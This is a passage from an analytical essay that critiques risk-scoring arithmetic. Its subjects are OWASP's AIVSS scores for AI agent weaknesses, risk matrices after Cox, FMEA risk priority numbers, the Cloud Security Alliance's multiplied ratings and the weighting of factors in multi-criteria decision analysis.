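OWASP said it chose this deliberately to treat the flaw and the agent as equally important. For memory manipulation, with the same CVSS score of 5.8 and a factor sum of 6.0, the result was (5.8 + 6.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 5.7, which is Medium. In the later version, the score is 8.9.

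Part of the increase comes from new ratings. Between the versions, OWASP replaced the factor for goal-driven planning with one for natural language and re-rated the examples. The older figure also contains an error, because the ten ratings listed for this example add up to 5.5, not 6.0. Running each factor sum through both formulas separates the effects.

| Factor sum for memory manipulation | v0.5 formula | v0.8 formula |
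|---|---|---|
| 5.5 (the v0.5 ratings, added correctly) | 5.5, Medium | 8.0, High |
| 6.0 (the sum printed in v0.5) | 5.7, Medium | 8.2, High |
| 7.5 (the v0.8 ratings) | 6.5, Medium | 8.9, High |

The new ratings add at most one point, and the new formula adds about two and a half. The main reason is that an average can fall below the CVSS score, whereas the new formula starts from that score and can only add to it before mitigation is applied.

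The change of formula also reverses rankings. The supply chain example, in which an attacker plants malicious code in a library that agents use, has a CVSS score of 9.3. In v0.5 its factor sum was only 1.0, because the agent was the victim of an ordinary software attack. The average brought the score down to 5.0, below memory manipulation. With the same factor sum, the v0.8 formula gives 9.4, above memory manipulation at 8.2.

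The factor sum for that example also went from 1.0 to 6.5, although the attack is essentially the same. Some of the new ratings don't match the rubric's definitions. Under the rubric, the rating for natural language depends on whether language drives the agent, but the supply chain example gets 0 on that factor because language plays no part in the attack. An assessor who followed the rubric literally could give the same agent a 1.

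Memory manipulation is one of several v0.5 examples with a wrong total. In seven of the ten examples, the printed factor sum is higher than the sum of the listed ratings, usually by 0.5 and by 1.5 for tool misuse. OWASP stated that it had adjusted the sums "to align with the specified risk ranking", so the resulting scores cannot count as evidence for that ranking. All ten sums in v0.8 are correct.

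*Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, still uses the old v0.5 formula. It justifies the average by noting that both scores run from 0 to 10. A shared range keeps the result between 0 and 10, but it does not show that a point of technical severity is equivalent to a point of agent capability. In one case, the paper combines a CVSS score of 8.9 with a factor sum of 5.0 and gets 6.7 (Medium). The v0.8 formula gives 9.4 (Critical) for the same two numbers.

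Deciding which formula is closer to the truth would require outside evidence, such as incident records or experts' judgements of the same scenarios. In December 2025, OWASP surveyed its contributors about the relative severity of the ten kinds of weakness. They ranked access control violations first, followed closely by critical systems and goal manipulation. Yet goal manipulation has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the formula, because the contributors ranked whole categories, while the score is for one mild scenario in which an assistant gives inaccurate answers.

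### Constraining the agent or patching the flaw

Much of what is useful in AIVSS does not depend on the sum. The rubric requires assessors to ask specific questions, such as whether an agent keeps its memory between sessions and whether anyone can trace why it acted. If two assessors disagree, they can see which factor they disagree on. The standard report format requires all ten ratings alongside the final score, so an organisation that distrusts the value 0.5 can recalculate its scores with another value or compare the sets of ratings directly.

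Collecting the ratings takes effort, though. Westcott, whose company sells a competing approach that monitors software as it runs, argues that few organisations have the expertise to do it and that agents change too quickly. OWASP wants a new assessment whenever a change may alter the risk. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had 555 releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them met that condition, a user would have had to rescore a single weakness at least 15 times.

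The scheme also draws attention to the agent's traits. Goal manipulation has a CVSS score of 2.1 and an AIVSS score of 7.1, so most of the AIVSS score comes from those traits. For such findings, OWASP advises limiting the agent, for example by giving it less autonomy, fewer tools or a shorter memory, rather than concentrating on the technical flaw. Removing this agent's long-term memory and its ability to modify itself lowers the factor sum from 6.5 to 4.5 and the AIVSS score to 5.5. Both changes lower the score whatever number is assigned to "partial".

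However, the formula understates how much patching achieves, because lowering the CVSS score increases the points added for the agent's traits. If a partial fix brings the flaw from 2.1 down to 1.0, the AIVSS score falls only from 7.1 to 6.7. At a CVSS score of 0, which means no security impact, the formula would still give 6.3. OWASP calls the agent's capabilities a "force multiplier", but multiplying zero gives zero. The advice to constrain the agent may well be right, and the list of full ratings shows where to start, but patching has a small effect on the score partly because of how the formula works.

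## What risk matrices and multiplied ratings lose

Nobody has measured how much risk "partial" autonomy adds, so OWASP had to pick a number for it. Many risk schemes outside AI start instead with measurable quantities, such as how often a machine leaks and how much it leaks each time, then sort them into categories and combine the categories. The sorting discards information, which can put two hazards in the wrong order.

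### Two fuel leaks

The usual tool for this is a *risk matrix*, a table that turns a likelihood category and a consequence category into a risk level. Krisper uses an example from *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008), the best-known critique of these tables, to show how a matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The US military standard MIL-STD-882C has five frequency categories, up to "frequent", and four severity categories, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Both spills arguably count as frequent. The one-ounce spill is negligible in severity, so it is rated Medium. The ten-pound spill is marginal or even critical, so it is rated High. But the first machine loses 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

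The big spill is 160 times the size of the small one, but the small one happens 840 times as often. The two spills fall into different severity categories but share the top frequency category, so only the difference in size affects the rating. Ten pounds spilled at once may do more damage than the same amount spilled in small doses. That could be a good reason to rank the big spill higher, but the High rating is not based on it.

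A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls *range compression*. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel), a 2014 review of how the oil and gas industry uses these tables, describes a drilling matrix whose top consequence category is any loss above $20 million. A loss of $50 billion, about what the Macondo blowout cost BP, would get the same score of 6 as a loss of $21 million. The lower scores are also compressed. Moving from "moderate" to "major" raises the midpoint of the loss range by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by 33%, from 3 to 4.

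### What a consistent matrix looks like

Cox asked what a matrix would need in order to agree with a numerical measure of risk. The analysis gives each hazard a likelihood and a severity between 0 and 1, and defines its risk as the product of the two. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009, explains the three conditions that Cox set:

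- *Weak consistency*: every hazard that could fall in the top category is riskier than every hazard that could fall in the bottom one.
- *Betweenness*: when likelihood and severity rise gradually together, a hazard cannot jump from the bottom category to the top one without passing through another.
- *Consistent colouring*: hazards with equal risk get the same category. No matrix can fully achieve this, so Cox requires it only for the top and bottom categories.

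Under weak consistency, High and Low cells can't share an edge, so a matrix needs at least three categories. On a chart with severity running across and likelihood running up, hazards of equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher severity needs a lower likelihood to give the same product. If a High cell sits directly to the right of a Low cell, one of these curves passes through the middle of their shared edge. Part of the Low cell just left of the edge lies above this curve, where risk is higher, and part of the High cell just right of the edge lies below it, where risk is lower. Some Low hazards are then riskier than some High ones, which violates weak consistency.

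All three conditions together imply that the whole left column and bottom row must be Low, and that no cell in the next column or row can be High. With three categories, only one 3×3 matrix remains:

| Likelihood | Severity 0 to 1/3 | Severity 1/3 to 2/3 | Severity 2/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 to 1 | Low | Medium | High |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 0 to 1/3 | Low | Low | Low |

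Even this matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. A hazard with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.35 has a risk of 0.12 and is rated Medium, while one with likelihood 0.95 and severity 0.3 has a risk of 0.29 and is rated Low. Only comparisons between High and Low are reliable, because Low risks never exceed 1/3 and High risks never fall below 4/9.

Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The share depends on the matrix and on the mix of hazards. If likelihood and severity are independent and every value is equally likely, one cell in nine of the 3×3 matrix is High and five in nine are Low. The chance of drawing one hazard of each kind is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or 12%. The only consistent 4×4 matrix has four High cells and seven Low ones, which gives 22%. These are the best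 cases for matrices of their size, and most published matrices are worse. Thomas and colleagues examined 30 oil and gas papers that recommend matrices, and every one broke at least one of Cox's rules.

Following the rules would not have helped with the fuel leaks. The rules put the whole lowest severity category in Low, so the one-ounce leak would have dropped from Medium to Low. Cox's proof doesn't cover the leaks because it treats likelihood as a probability, which cannot exceed 1, and a machine can leak any number of times a week.

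### When a matrix is worse than a coin

Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more likely hazards tend to be less severe. For example, take a 2×2 matrix that splits both scales at 0.5. A hazard is High if both values are in the upper half, Medium if one is, and Low if neither is. Suppose each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and its risk is their product. A Medium hazard then has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its risk is below 0.125. A Low hazard has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its risk is at least 0.125. The matrix therefore rates every Medium hazard above every Low one, even though the Low hazards have higher risk.

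Under that assumption, every Medium hazard has one value of at least 0.5 and another of at most 0.25, so its risk is at most 0.125. Every Low hazard has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, and its risk is above 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks the less risky hazard higher whenever two hazards get different ratings, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

Real hazards don't line up so neatly, but Eight to Late points out that the general pattern is common, because many organisations face both frequent small problems and rare large ones. If the more likely hazards are always the more severe ones too, the matrix may tie two hazards but never reverses their order. Judging how badly a matrix performs therefore requires some idea of how likelihood and severity are related in the cases at hand.

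All these results assume that risk is likelihood times severity. A reader of the blog post objected that both are usually uncertain and should be treated as probability distributions instead of single numbers. The blogger agreed, and replied that Cox's results apply to the many analyses that use the simple formula.

### Turning the scale upside down

In many matrices, each category has a number, and the analyst ranks hazards by multiplying their numbers for likelihood and severity. Thomas and colleagues tested this method on a published drilling example, in which fluid loss in a section of a well can lead to three bad outcomes. Most of the 30 papers they reviewed give the worst category the highest number, but five give it the lowest, so in those five a low product means a high priority.

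| Outcome | Likelihood | Typical loss | Expected loss | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) |

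Reversing the numbering moves the blowout from last place to first. The blowout also ranks first by expected loss, although that calculation uses an assumed upper limit of $80 million for a blowout. Neither set of products matches the full ranking by expected loss.

Multiplying the ratings causes the reversal. Inverting a six-level scale replaces each rating s with 7 − s. If the analyst had added the ratings instead, the sums would have been 9, 8 and 8 on the usual scale and 5, 6 and 6 on the inverted one, and severe fluid losses would have ranked first both times. But adding would still have ranked the blowout below the outcome with the smallest expected loss.

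Thomas and colleagues also kept the numbers and moved the boundaries between the likelihood categories. They set the lowest boundary at 1% and made each of the others a fixed multiple of the one before. With a multiple of 2.15, the boundaries are at 1%, 2.2%, 4.6%, 9.9% and 21.4%, and a well-control problem ranks first with a product of 25, ahead of the other two outcomes at 24. With a multiple of 2.25, two boundaries move just past the likelihoods of a blowout and a well-control problem. Their products fall to 18 and 20, so the third outcome, still at 24, now ranks first even though nothing about the well has changed.

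Assessors can make range compression worse by avoiding the extreme categories, which leaves part of the scale unused. In the six papers with enough data to check, 83% of the likelihood scores were in the middle categories, but only 52% of the consequence scores were. On a five-level scale, an even spread would put 60% of the scores in the middle three, so the evidence that assessors avoid the extremes is mixed.

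### One thousand combinations, 120 scores

Engineers use a method called failure mode and effects analysis to list the ways a product could fail and decide which to fix first. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They then multiply the three ratings to get the *risk priority number*, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

Only 120 of those 1,000 numbers can occur. The product doesn't depend on which scale each rating came from, so the 1,000 possible profiles reduce to 220 sets of three numbers. Some of these sets also have the same product, as 1 × 6 × 10 and 3 × 4 × 5 both equal 60. The count of 120 comes from grouping the products by how many of the three ratings are 5 or 10, which is also the number of times 5 divides the product. There are 64 distinct products with no such ratings, 36 with one, 16 with two and 4 with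 three (125, 250, 500 and 1,000).

The values are also unevenly spaced. The four highest are 1,000, 900, 810 and 800. Raising or lowering one rating by a single step can change the product by 100 points at the top of the scale but by only one point at the bottom.

Very different failures can have the same risk priority number. Suppose a brake defect has the top severity rating of 10, almost never occurs (1) and is hard to detect (8). Multiplying these ratings gives 80. A rattling dashboard rated 2 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 5 for detection also scores 80. If better inspections lower the brake defect's detection rating from 8 to 4, its score drops to 40, half that of the rattle. Krisper objects that a hazard is no less severe because someone can detect it. Detection still belongs in the assessment, because catching a defect before the car leaves the factory prevents harm, but we can't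 infer from a drop in the rating from 8 to 4 that the risk has halved.

Krisper also criticises the severity scale for putting annoyances, lost secondary functions, lost primary functions and safety failures on a single range from 1 to 10. A brake failure that could kill someone is then rated only a few times as severe as a rattle, and multiplying the ratings carries that ratio into the result.

Multiplying works for quantities measured from a true zero, which category numbers lack. For such quantities, it has an advantage over adding, because the choice of units doesn't change how the products compare. The first fuel leak loses 5.25 times as much as the second whether one measures in ounces or pounds, per hour or per week. If one added the size of a spill to its frequency, the comparison would depend on the units, as it does when adding weight to height.

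### The Cloud Security Alliance's method

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to AI:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

| Factor | Low = 1 | Medium = 2 | High = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Nonessential convenience | Affects customers or staff, with workable fallbacks | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
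| Autonomy | Makes recommendations that a human reviews | Takes limited actions, with approvals or other constraints | Chains tools, launches jobs or adapts its behaviour |
| Permission | Narrow, read-only access to nonsensitive data | Some writing, or reading of sensitive data under tight controls | Can change production systems or policies, or impersonate users |
| Impact | Isolated and easy to undo | No description | Spreads widely and is hard to undo |

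The document describes a "five-point anchor scale" for each factor, but its scoring table has only three levels. One of its two scored examples, an agent that can change access policies in a live system, has ratings of (3, 2, 3, 3). The printed score is 48, but those ratings multiply to 54, and no four ratings of 1, 2 or 3 multiply to 48.

The score is supposed to help place a system in a Low, Medium or High tier, which determines how many of the Alliance's 240 or so security controls the system needs. The Alliance describes the tiers in words but doesn't give the scores that separate them. A failure of a low-risk system causes minor inconvenience, a failure of a medium-risk one causes harm that people can contain, and a failure of a high-risk one could be catastrophic. The Alliance places a customer service chatbot in Medium and a trading agent in High by reasoning about what could go wrong,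 without calculating a score for either.

Gamut's *ACRS*, a vendor's scheme that also multiplies four three-level ratings, does publish boundaries. Scores below 9 are Low, scores from 9 up to just below 37 are Medium, and the rest are High. The only possible products above 36 are 54 and 81, so a system is High only if it has at least three ratings of 3 and no rating of 1. Of the 81 possible profiles, 5 meet this condition.

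Two invented systems can show how changing the numerals affects the result of the Alliance's formula. One is a monitoring agent that a bank depends on. It launches its own checks without approval, but it can read only nonsensitive data and its mistakes are easy to undo, so its profile is (3, 3, 1, 1). The other is a support agent that issues refunds within set limits and has some access to customer records. Its mistakes are also easy to undo, so its profile is (2, 2, 2, 1).

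| Numerals for Low, Medium, High | Monitoring agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 25 | 27 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the Alliance's numerals, the monitoring agent scores higher. If Low, Medium and High are instead 1, 3 and 5, as would be natural on a five-point scale, the support agent scores higher. If the levels start at 0, a single Low rating makes the product 0, so both agents tie with a system that is Low on every factor.

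All three numberings have equal steps, so proving that the levels are evenly spaced would not be enough to show which agent is riskier by the product. A product also requires a true zero, and the level descriptions don't identify one. Even spacing would be enough for the sum, provided that every factor uses the same numbering. The monitoring agent has the higher sum in all three rows (8 to 7, 12 to 10 and 4 to 3).

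In a press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said that the score "quantifies the potential consequences of failure or misuse". The written levels don't support such a strong claim. The Alliance also tells companies that small improvements in autonomy or permissions can greatly reduce the total, because the factors multiply. Lowering the access-policy agent's autonomy from Medium to Low halves its score, from 54 to 27. If the levels were numbered 1, 3 and 5 instead, the same change would cut the score by two thirds. The change probably makes the agent safer, but the size of the drop in its score depends on the numbers assigned to the levels.

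Other parts of the method are sounder. The Cloud Security Alliance tells assessors to write down their reasons for each rating and to keep the four ratings alongside the total, because vendors with the same score can have "very different risk shapes". With the numerals 1, 2 and 3, equal products always come from the same levels in a different order, so the only information lost is which factor has which level. That can still matter a great deal, because an agent with full access to production systems and low criticality needs different controls from one with the two ratings swapped.

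### How people read the numbers

A matrix might still help people think clearly about risk, even if its arithmetic is poor. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with UK adults. The experiments used materials based on the UK's National Risk Register, whose five likelihood categories each represent a likelihood about five times that of the one below.

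In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw two flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two risks a flood defence had reduced more. Average scores were low and similar, at 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for the one with square cells, 7.75 for the one with growing cells and 7.2 for the paragraph. Only people who saw the matrix with growing cells scored significantly higher than those who read the paragraph, and the effect was small.

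The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the axes. Half saw the levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. Everyone was told that each level was five times as large as the one before. The first group averaged 7.6 out of 18, and the second averaged 10.4. Some questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the fivefold labels. Without those questions, the second group's advantage was a little smaller but still large.

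The numerals affect readers as well as formulas. Many people seem to treat 1 to 5 as equal steps even after reading that they are not. The participants were members of the public comparing abstract risks labelled A and B, so the results may not apply to professionals who use matrices every week. The experiments also measured understanding, and better understanding does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

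According to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, which ran the experiments, the UK government used the matrix with growing cells in its 2020 National Risk Register. The fivefold numbers suit the register's likelihood scale, whose categories have known ranges, but its impact scale is only ordinal. Numbering the impact levels 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 would imply that each is five times as bad as the last, which would need evidence.

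### The case for keeping matrices

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts most of Cox's criticisms but thinks they overlook how people use matrices. Talbot, who helped build risk assessment software that includes matrices, values them mainly because they get people to discuss risks in an orderly way, which sometimes matters more than the rating itself. In this view, a matrix shows which risks need attention, and whether one ranks third or fourth hardly matters. Managers then choose what to do based on costs and the available controls.

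In one of Talbot's examples, a team assesses the risk that someone slips on water from a leaking kitchen pipe. At first they rate an injury as unlikely and its consequences as insignificant. Then they check the records, find more than seven such incidents in ten years, and realise that an injury would also lead to an internal inquiry. The rating rises from Very Low to Low, but the useful result is the check of the records. Talbot adds that a plumber costs so little that the company should probably fix the pipe whatever the rating.

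Talbot also acknowledges range compression, and in another article plots five hypothetical risks that are all rated Medium, although their expected losses range from $9,000 to $10 million. Talbot proposes better inputs as the remedy, because critics often test a poorly defined matrix in isolation. A team should specify what could happen, to what, from what source and with what consequence, since "climate change" or "terrorism" is too vague for anyone to rate. Clear descriptions help different teams reach similar ratings, but they would not have helped with the fuel leaks, where the category boundaries caused the error even though both spills were described exactly.

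Talbot also argues that no tool can reliably compare more than a small share of hazards. That may be true when nobody knows the likelihoods or losses, but in the fuel example, multiplying the measured amounts gives the right answer. Adding the two ratings can also rank risks differently from multiplying them, contrary to Talbot's claim that both methods give the same results for setting priorities. On a 5×5 matrix, the ratings 1 and 5 add up to 6 and multiply to 5, while 2 and 3 add up to 5 and multiply to 6, so adding ranks the first risk higher and multiplying ranks the second higher.

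The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements built into them, while Thomas and colleagues want to abandon them but concede that anything that starts a discussion of risk is better than nothing. Thomas and colleagues found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions. Talbot's defence supports using a matrix as one input to a meeting much more than it supports assigning controls automatically from the score. Since the benefit comes from the discussion and the written categories, a team could get it without multiplying the ratings.

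### A matrix for weather warnings

Weather services must turn forecasts into a few warning levels that the public can understand, so they have a practical reason to repair the risk matrix instead of abandoning it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025), by Taggart and Wilke of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, proposes a design in which the warning never becomes milder when the threat grows, and illustrates it with heavy rain in Sydney.

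Their matrix sets numerical boundaries for both severity and likelihood. Rainfall over 24 hours counts as at least moderate above 100 mm, at least severe above 150 mm, and extreme above 200 mm. The forecaster estimates the probability of passing each threshold and places it in one of four categories: under 10%, 10 to 40%, 40 to 70%, or 70% and over. This selects one cell for each threshold, and the service issues the highest warning level among them. The matrix has no numerals to add or multiply, and its warning levels never fall as severity or likelihood increases.

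The categories are designed to overlap, so extreme rain also counts as severe and moderate. Taggart and Wilke use two forecasts to show why. Forecast A gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain. Forecast B gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If the categories were separate, Forecast B would lead to a Yellow Warning, but Forecast A would lead to no warning because each of its probabilities is below 10%. With overlapping categories, Forecast A also leads to a warning, because it gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain and an 18% chance of at least severe rain.

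Like Cox's consistent matrices, theirs puts the whole left column and bottom row at the lowest level. They do this because an unlikely storm is always possible, so any warning in the bottom row would, taken literally, never end. They note that the UK Met Office's published matrix has Yellow cells in that row, though the office doesn't warn constantly in practice.

The design guarantees less than Cox asked for. Two Yellow Warnings can still represent very different expected damage, and the agency has to decide which cells are Yellow and which are Orange. Forecasters also have more work to do, because they need a probability for every threshold. But the agency can check the forecasts against the rain that fell, and Taggart and Wilke provide a scoring method that gives forecasters their best average score when they report the categories that match the probabilities they actually believe.

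## Weights, trade-offs and factors that interact

Rainfall is measured in millimetres, so the Australian warning matrix does not depend on arbitrary numerals. Even if the office with the four AI systems had scales just as good, with equal steps between the levels of harm, autonomy and weakness of governance, adding the three ratings could still put the systems in the wrong order. The sum also needs the right weights, and each factor's contribution to the risk must not depend on the ratings of the others.

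### The additive value model

Both conditions come from multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that differ in several ways, such as houses that differ in price, size and location. In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) explains the *additive value model*:

v(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here x is a profile, and xᵢ is its rating on scale i. The function vᵢ turns that rating into points, usually from 0 at one end of the scale to 100 at the other. The weight wᵢ determines how much those points count, and Σ adds the weighted points across all the scales. More points mean more risk in a risk score, whereas for a house buyer they mean a better house. An office that adds its ratings is using this formula with evenly spaced points and equal weights.

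The points have to reflect how much better or worse one level is than another. Morton asks a house buyer to imagine waking up to find the house has moved from the outer zone of a city to the centre, and then to imagine it has moved only to the middle zone. If the second move would bring two thirds as much happiness as the first, the middle zone gets 67 points. Questions like this determine the spacing within one scale, but not how many points of location are worth a point of price.

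### A weight is an exchange rate

Morton compares points on different scales to amounts in different currencies, with the weights as exchange rates. Morton considers it meaningless to ask how important one criterion is compared with another, although people often set weights this way and will answer the question. Whether money or lives matter more depends on how much money and how many lives. Given those amounts, one can decide whether to pay a certain price for a safety feature that saves a certain number of lives.

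UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), makes the same point with the example of a family buying a car. Safety matters a great deal to the family, but it should have a low weight if all the cars they are considering are about equally safe, because it hardly helps them choose. The guidance tells officials never to derive weights from importance alone. It also warns that simple scoring and weighting does not comply with the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending.

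The usual remedy is *swing weighting*, which compares the full range of one scale with the full range of another. The office could adapt a question that Morton puts to house buyers by imagining a system rated 5 on all three scales and asking which rating it would most want to lower to 1. Suppose the office would choose harm first, then autonomy, then governance. The swing from 5 to 1 on harm gets a weight of 100. If the office thinks the same swing would reduce the risk 40% as much on autonomy and 30% as much on governance, those swings get weights of 40 and 30. If the steps within each scale are equal, one step is worth 25 points on harm, 10 on autonomy and 7.5 on governance.

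| System | Profile | Harm | Autonomy | Weakness of governance | Weighted total | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plant software) | (5, 2, 2) | 100 | 10 | 7.5 | 117.5 | 9 |
| B (claims agent) | (3, 3, 4) | 50 | 20 | 22.5 | 92.5 | 10 |
| D (playlist agent) | (1, 5, 5) | 0 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 11 |
| C (benefit drafts) | (3, 2, 2) | 50 | 10 | 7.5 | 67.5 | 7 |

The plant software moves from third place to first. These weights are invented, and another office might choose different ones. Equal weights are also a choice, because they imply that going from a nuisance to loss of life adds exactly as much risk as going from a tool that only makes suggestions to an agent that nobody watches. A is four steps above D on harm, and D is three steps above A on each of the other scales. If autonomy and governance count equally, A ranks above D only when a step of harm counts for more than one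 and a half steps of autonomy. An office that uses equal weights has assumed that it does not, even if nobody discussed the question.

### Widening a scale changes its weight

Suppose the harm scale runs from no loss to a loss of £1 million, and the office gives the full swing 100 points. It then extends the scale to £10 million to cover a bigger system. If ten times the loss is ten times as bad, the full swing should now get 1,000 points. If the office forgets to change the weight from 100, a loss of £1 million drops from 100 points to 10. That loss now counts for less than the full swing on autonomy, which is still worth 40 points, although nobody has changed their mind about money or autonomy.

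This requirement is decades old. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) states that the weights must be proportional to the relative value of one unit on each scale. People find this hard to follow. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), people adjusted their judgements too little when a range changed, with both methods tested. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) reports that when people stated each factor's importance directly, their weights did not respond to the range.

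Professional analysts make the same mistake. In *The use of MCDA in HTA*, Marsh, Sculpher and colleagues (2018) criticise the use of these methods to decide which treatments a health system should pay for. Among the analyses that reported how they set their weights, half used weighting methods that ignored the range of consequences. Some asked people to weigh a "major improvement" in a treatment's effect without saying how large it was. According to Marsh and colleagues, anyone who wants one set of weights for all future cases has to set them for the whole range of possible results or give up on a general scheme.

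AI risk schemes with written levels can meet this condition if their descriptions of the lowest and highest levels are specific enough, because those descriptions define the range. "Loss of life" gives the people who set the weights something to compare. But the Cloud Security Alliance's top level for impact, a failure that spreads widely and is hard to undo, could describe anything from a wrong email sent to thousands of customers to a regional power cut.

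A risk factor's importance also depends on how the model is used. Piorkowski and colleagues point out that fairness to people is irrelevant for a model that predicts manufacturing defects, and that a model behind a company firewall may face less danger from attackers. They see a conflict between adapting a score to each use and keeping scores comparable, but they don't resolve it.

### An agent that can do little harm

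In a plain sum, a low rating on one scale can offset a high rating on another, which is called *compensation*. The plant software's low ratings for autonomy and governance offset its 5 on harm. High ratings can also offset a low one. The playlist agent ranks first because it runs unsupervised and has no controls, even though the worst it can do is play the wrong songs.

Swing weights reduce the problem, but the playlist agent still ranks just above the tool that drafts benefit decisions. Raising the weight of harm from 100 to 106 would reverse their order. The formula would still give the playlist agent 70 points for its freedom and poor controls, as many as it would give an unsupervised agent in a chemical plant with the same two ratings.

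Additive models cause the same problem in health economics. The one that Marsh and colleagues examined could give a placebo up to 0.914 points out of 1 if it did well on everything except its effect on patients. In *Treacle and smallpox*, Morton (2016) proposes two tests for such models. A completely ineffective treatment, like the Venice treacle that doctors once gave to plague patients, must not outscore one that does some good. A treatment for a disease that nobody has any more, like smallpox, must not outscore one for a disease that people do have. Morton examined a published model with seven criteria, in which option Y scored 7.87 and option Z scored 3.05. After Morton set Y's scores for need and effectiveness to zero, Y still scored 5.04, more than Z.

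Morton argues that nobody should trust a rule in hard cases if it gives absurd results in obvious ones, even if the obvious cases, such as a health service considering treacle, would never come up in practice. Similarly, the office may not need a formula for the playlist agent, but it might well want one to choose between the plant software and the claims agent.

### When one factor changes what another is worth

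The additive model fails these tests because it assumes *mutual preferential independence*. This means that, for any choice of shared factors, if two options have the same levels on those factors, their order never depends on what those levels are. Conjoint measurement uses this kind of independence to prove that suitable numbers exist.

An assessor can check the condition by asking: "Two systems have the same autonomy rating. The first is rated 4 for harm and 2 for weakness of governance, and the second is rated 3 and 5. Which is riskier, and does your answer depend on how autonomous they both are?" If a person approves every action, monitoring and clear responsibility may hardly matter, so the first system looks riskier because it could do more harm. If both systems act with nobody watching, the second may look riskier because nothing would stop its mistakes. A weighted sum cannot represent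 both judgements. Whatever the weights, the shared autonomy rating adds the same amount to both totals, so the ranking of the two systems is the same at every level of autonomy.

An assessor who starts an answer with "it depends on" has probably found an interaction between factors. The UK government guidance tells officials to watch for this phrase. Morton would give the same answer when asked how much the severity of a disease matters, because that depends on whether the treatment works. Analysts can always get a number by pressing for one, but it will leave out the interaction, which is the most useful thing the assessor had to tell them.

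A simple model of losses explains why harm, autonomy and governance interact:

Expected loss = probability of a harmful failure × severity × share of the harm that controls fail to stop

Autonomy mainly affects the probability, because an agent that acts without approval has more chances to do damage. Governance mainly affects the last term. The estimates below are invented but fit the ratings, so two systems with the same rating on a scale get the same figure.

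| System | Probability per year | Severity | Share not stopped | Expected loss per year | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plant software) | 3% | £100 million | 20% | £600,000 | 9 |
| B (claims agent) | 10% | £300,000 | 60% | £18,000 | 10 |
| C (benefit drafts) | 3% | £300,000 | 20% | £1,800 | 7 |
| D (playlist agent) | 100% | £1,000 | 100% | £1,000 | 11 |

The playlist agent now ranks last. Its expected loss cannot exceed £1,000, which is the most that could be lost even if it were certain to fail and nothing stopped it. The plant software would still rank first if its estimate were thirty times too high. However, the severity figure must cover all the failures in a year. If the playlist agent caused a separate £1,000 loss every few hours, the total would be well over £1 million and it would be the riskiest of the four.

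In this model, better governance removes a percentage of the loss, not a fixed amount. Halving the share that controls fail to stop saves £300,000 a year at the chemical plant and £500 for the playlists. If the ratings are added instead, improving governance by one level takes the same number of points off both scores.

Security specialists often describe controls this way. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) reports that running an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, cuts its remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6, and isolating it in the cloud or a container cuts it by about 6. These figures come from a security vendor's ratings of 100 agents, not from recorded losses, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

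When factors interact, Morton suggests either merging or multiplying them. A house buyer who wants either a park or a swimming pool nearby can merge the two criteria into "somewhere to exercise". The office could likewise ask its assessors for a single rating of the harm that remains likely with the present supervision and controls. Health economists multiply the length of a life by its quality to get quality-adjusted life years, because perfect health that lasts no time is worth nothing. The office could do the same if it had estimates like those in the table, but multiplying its ratings from 1 to 5 would not be meaningful because they have no true zero.

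### When adding is close enough

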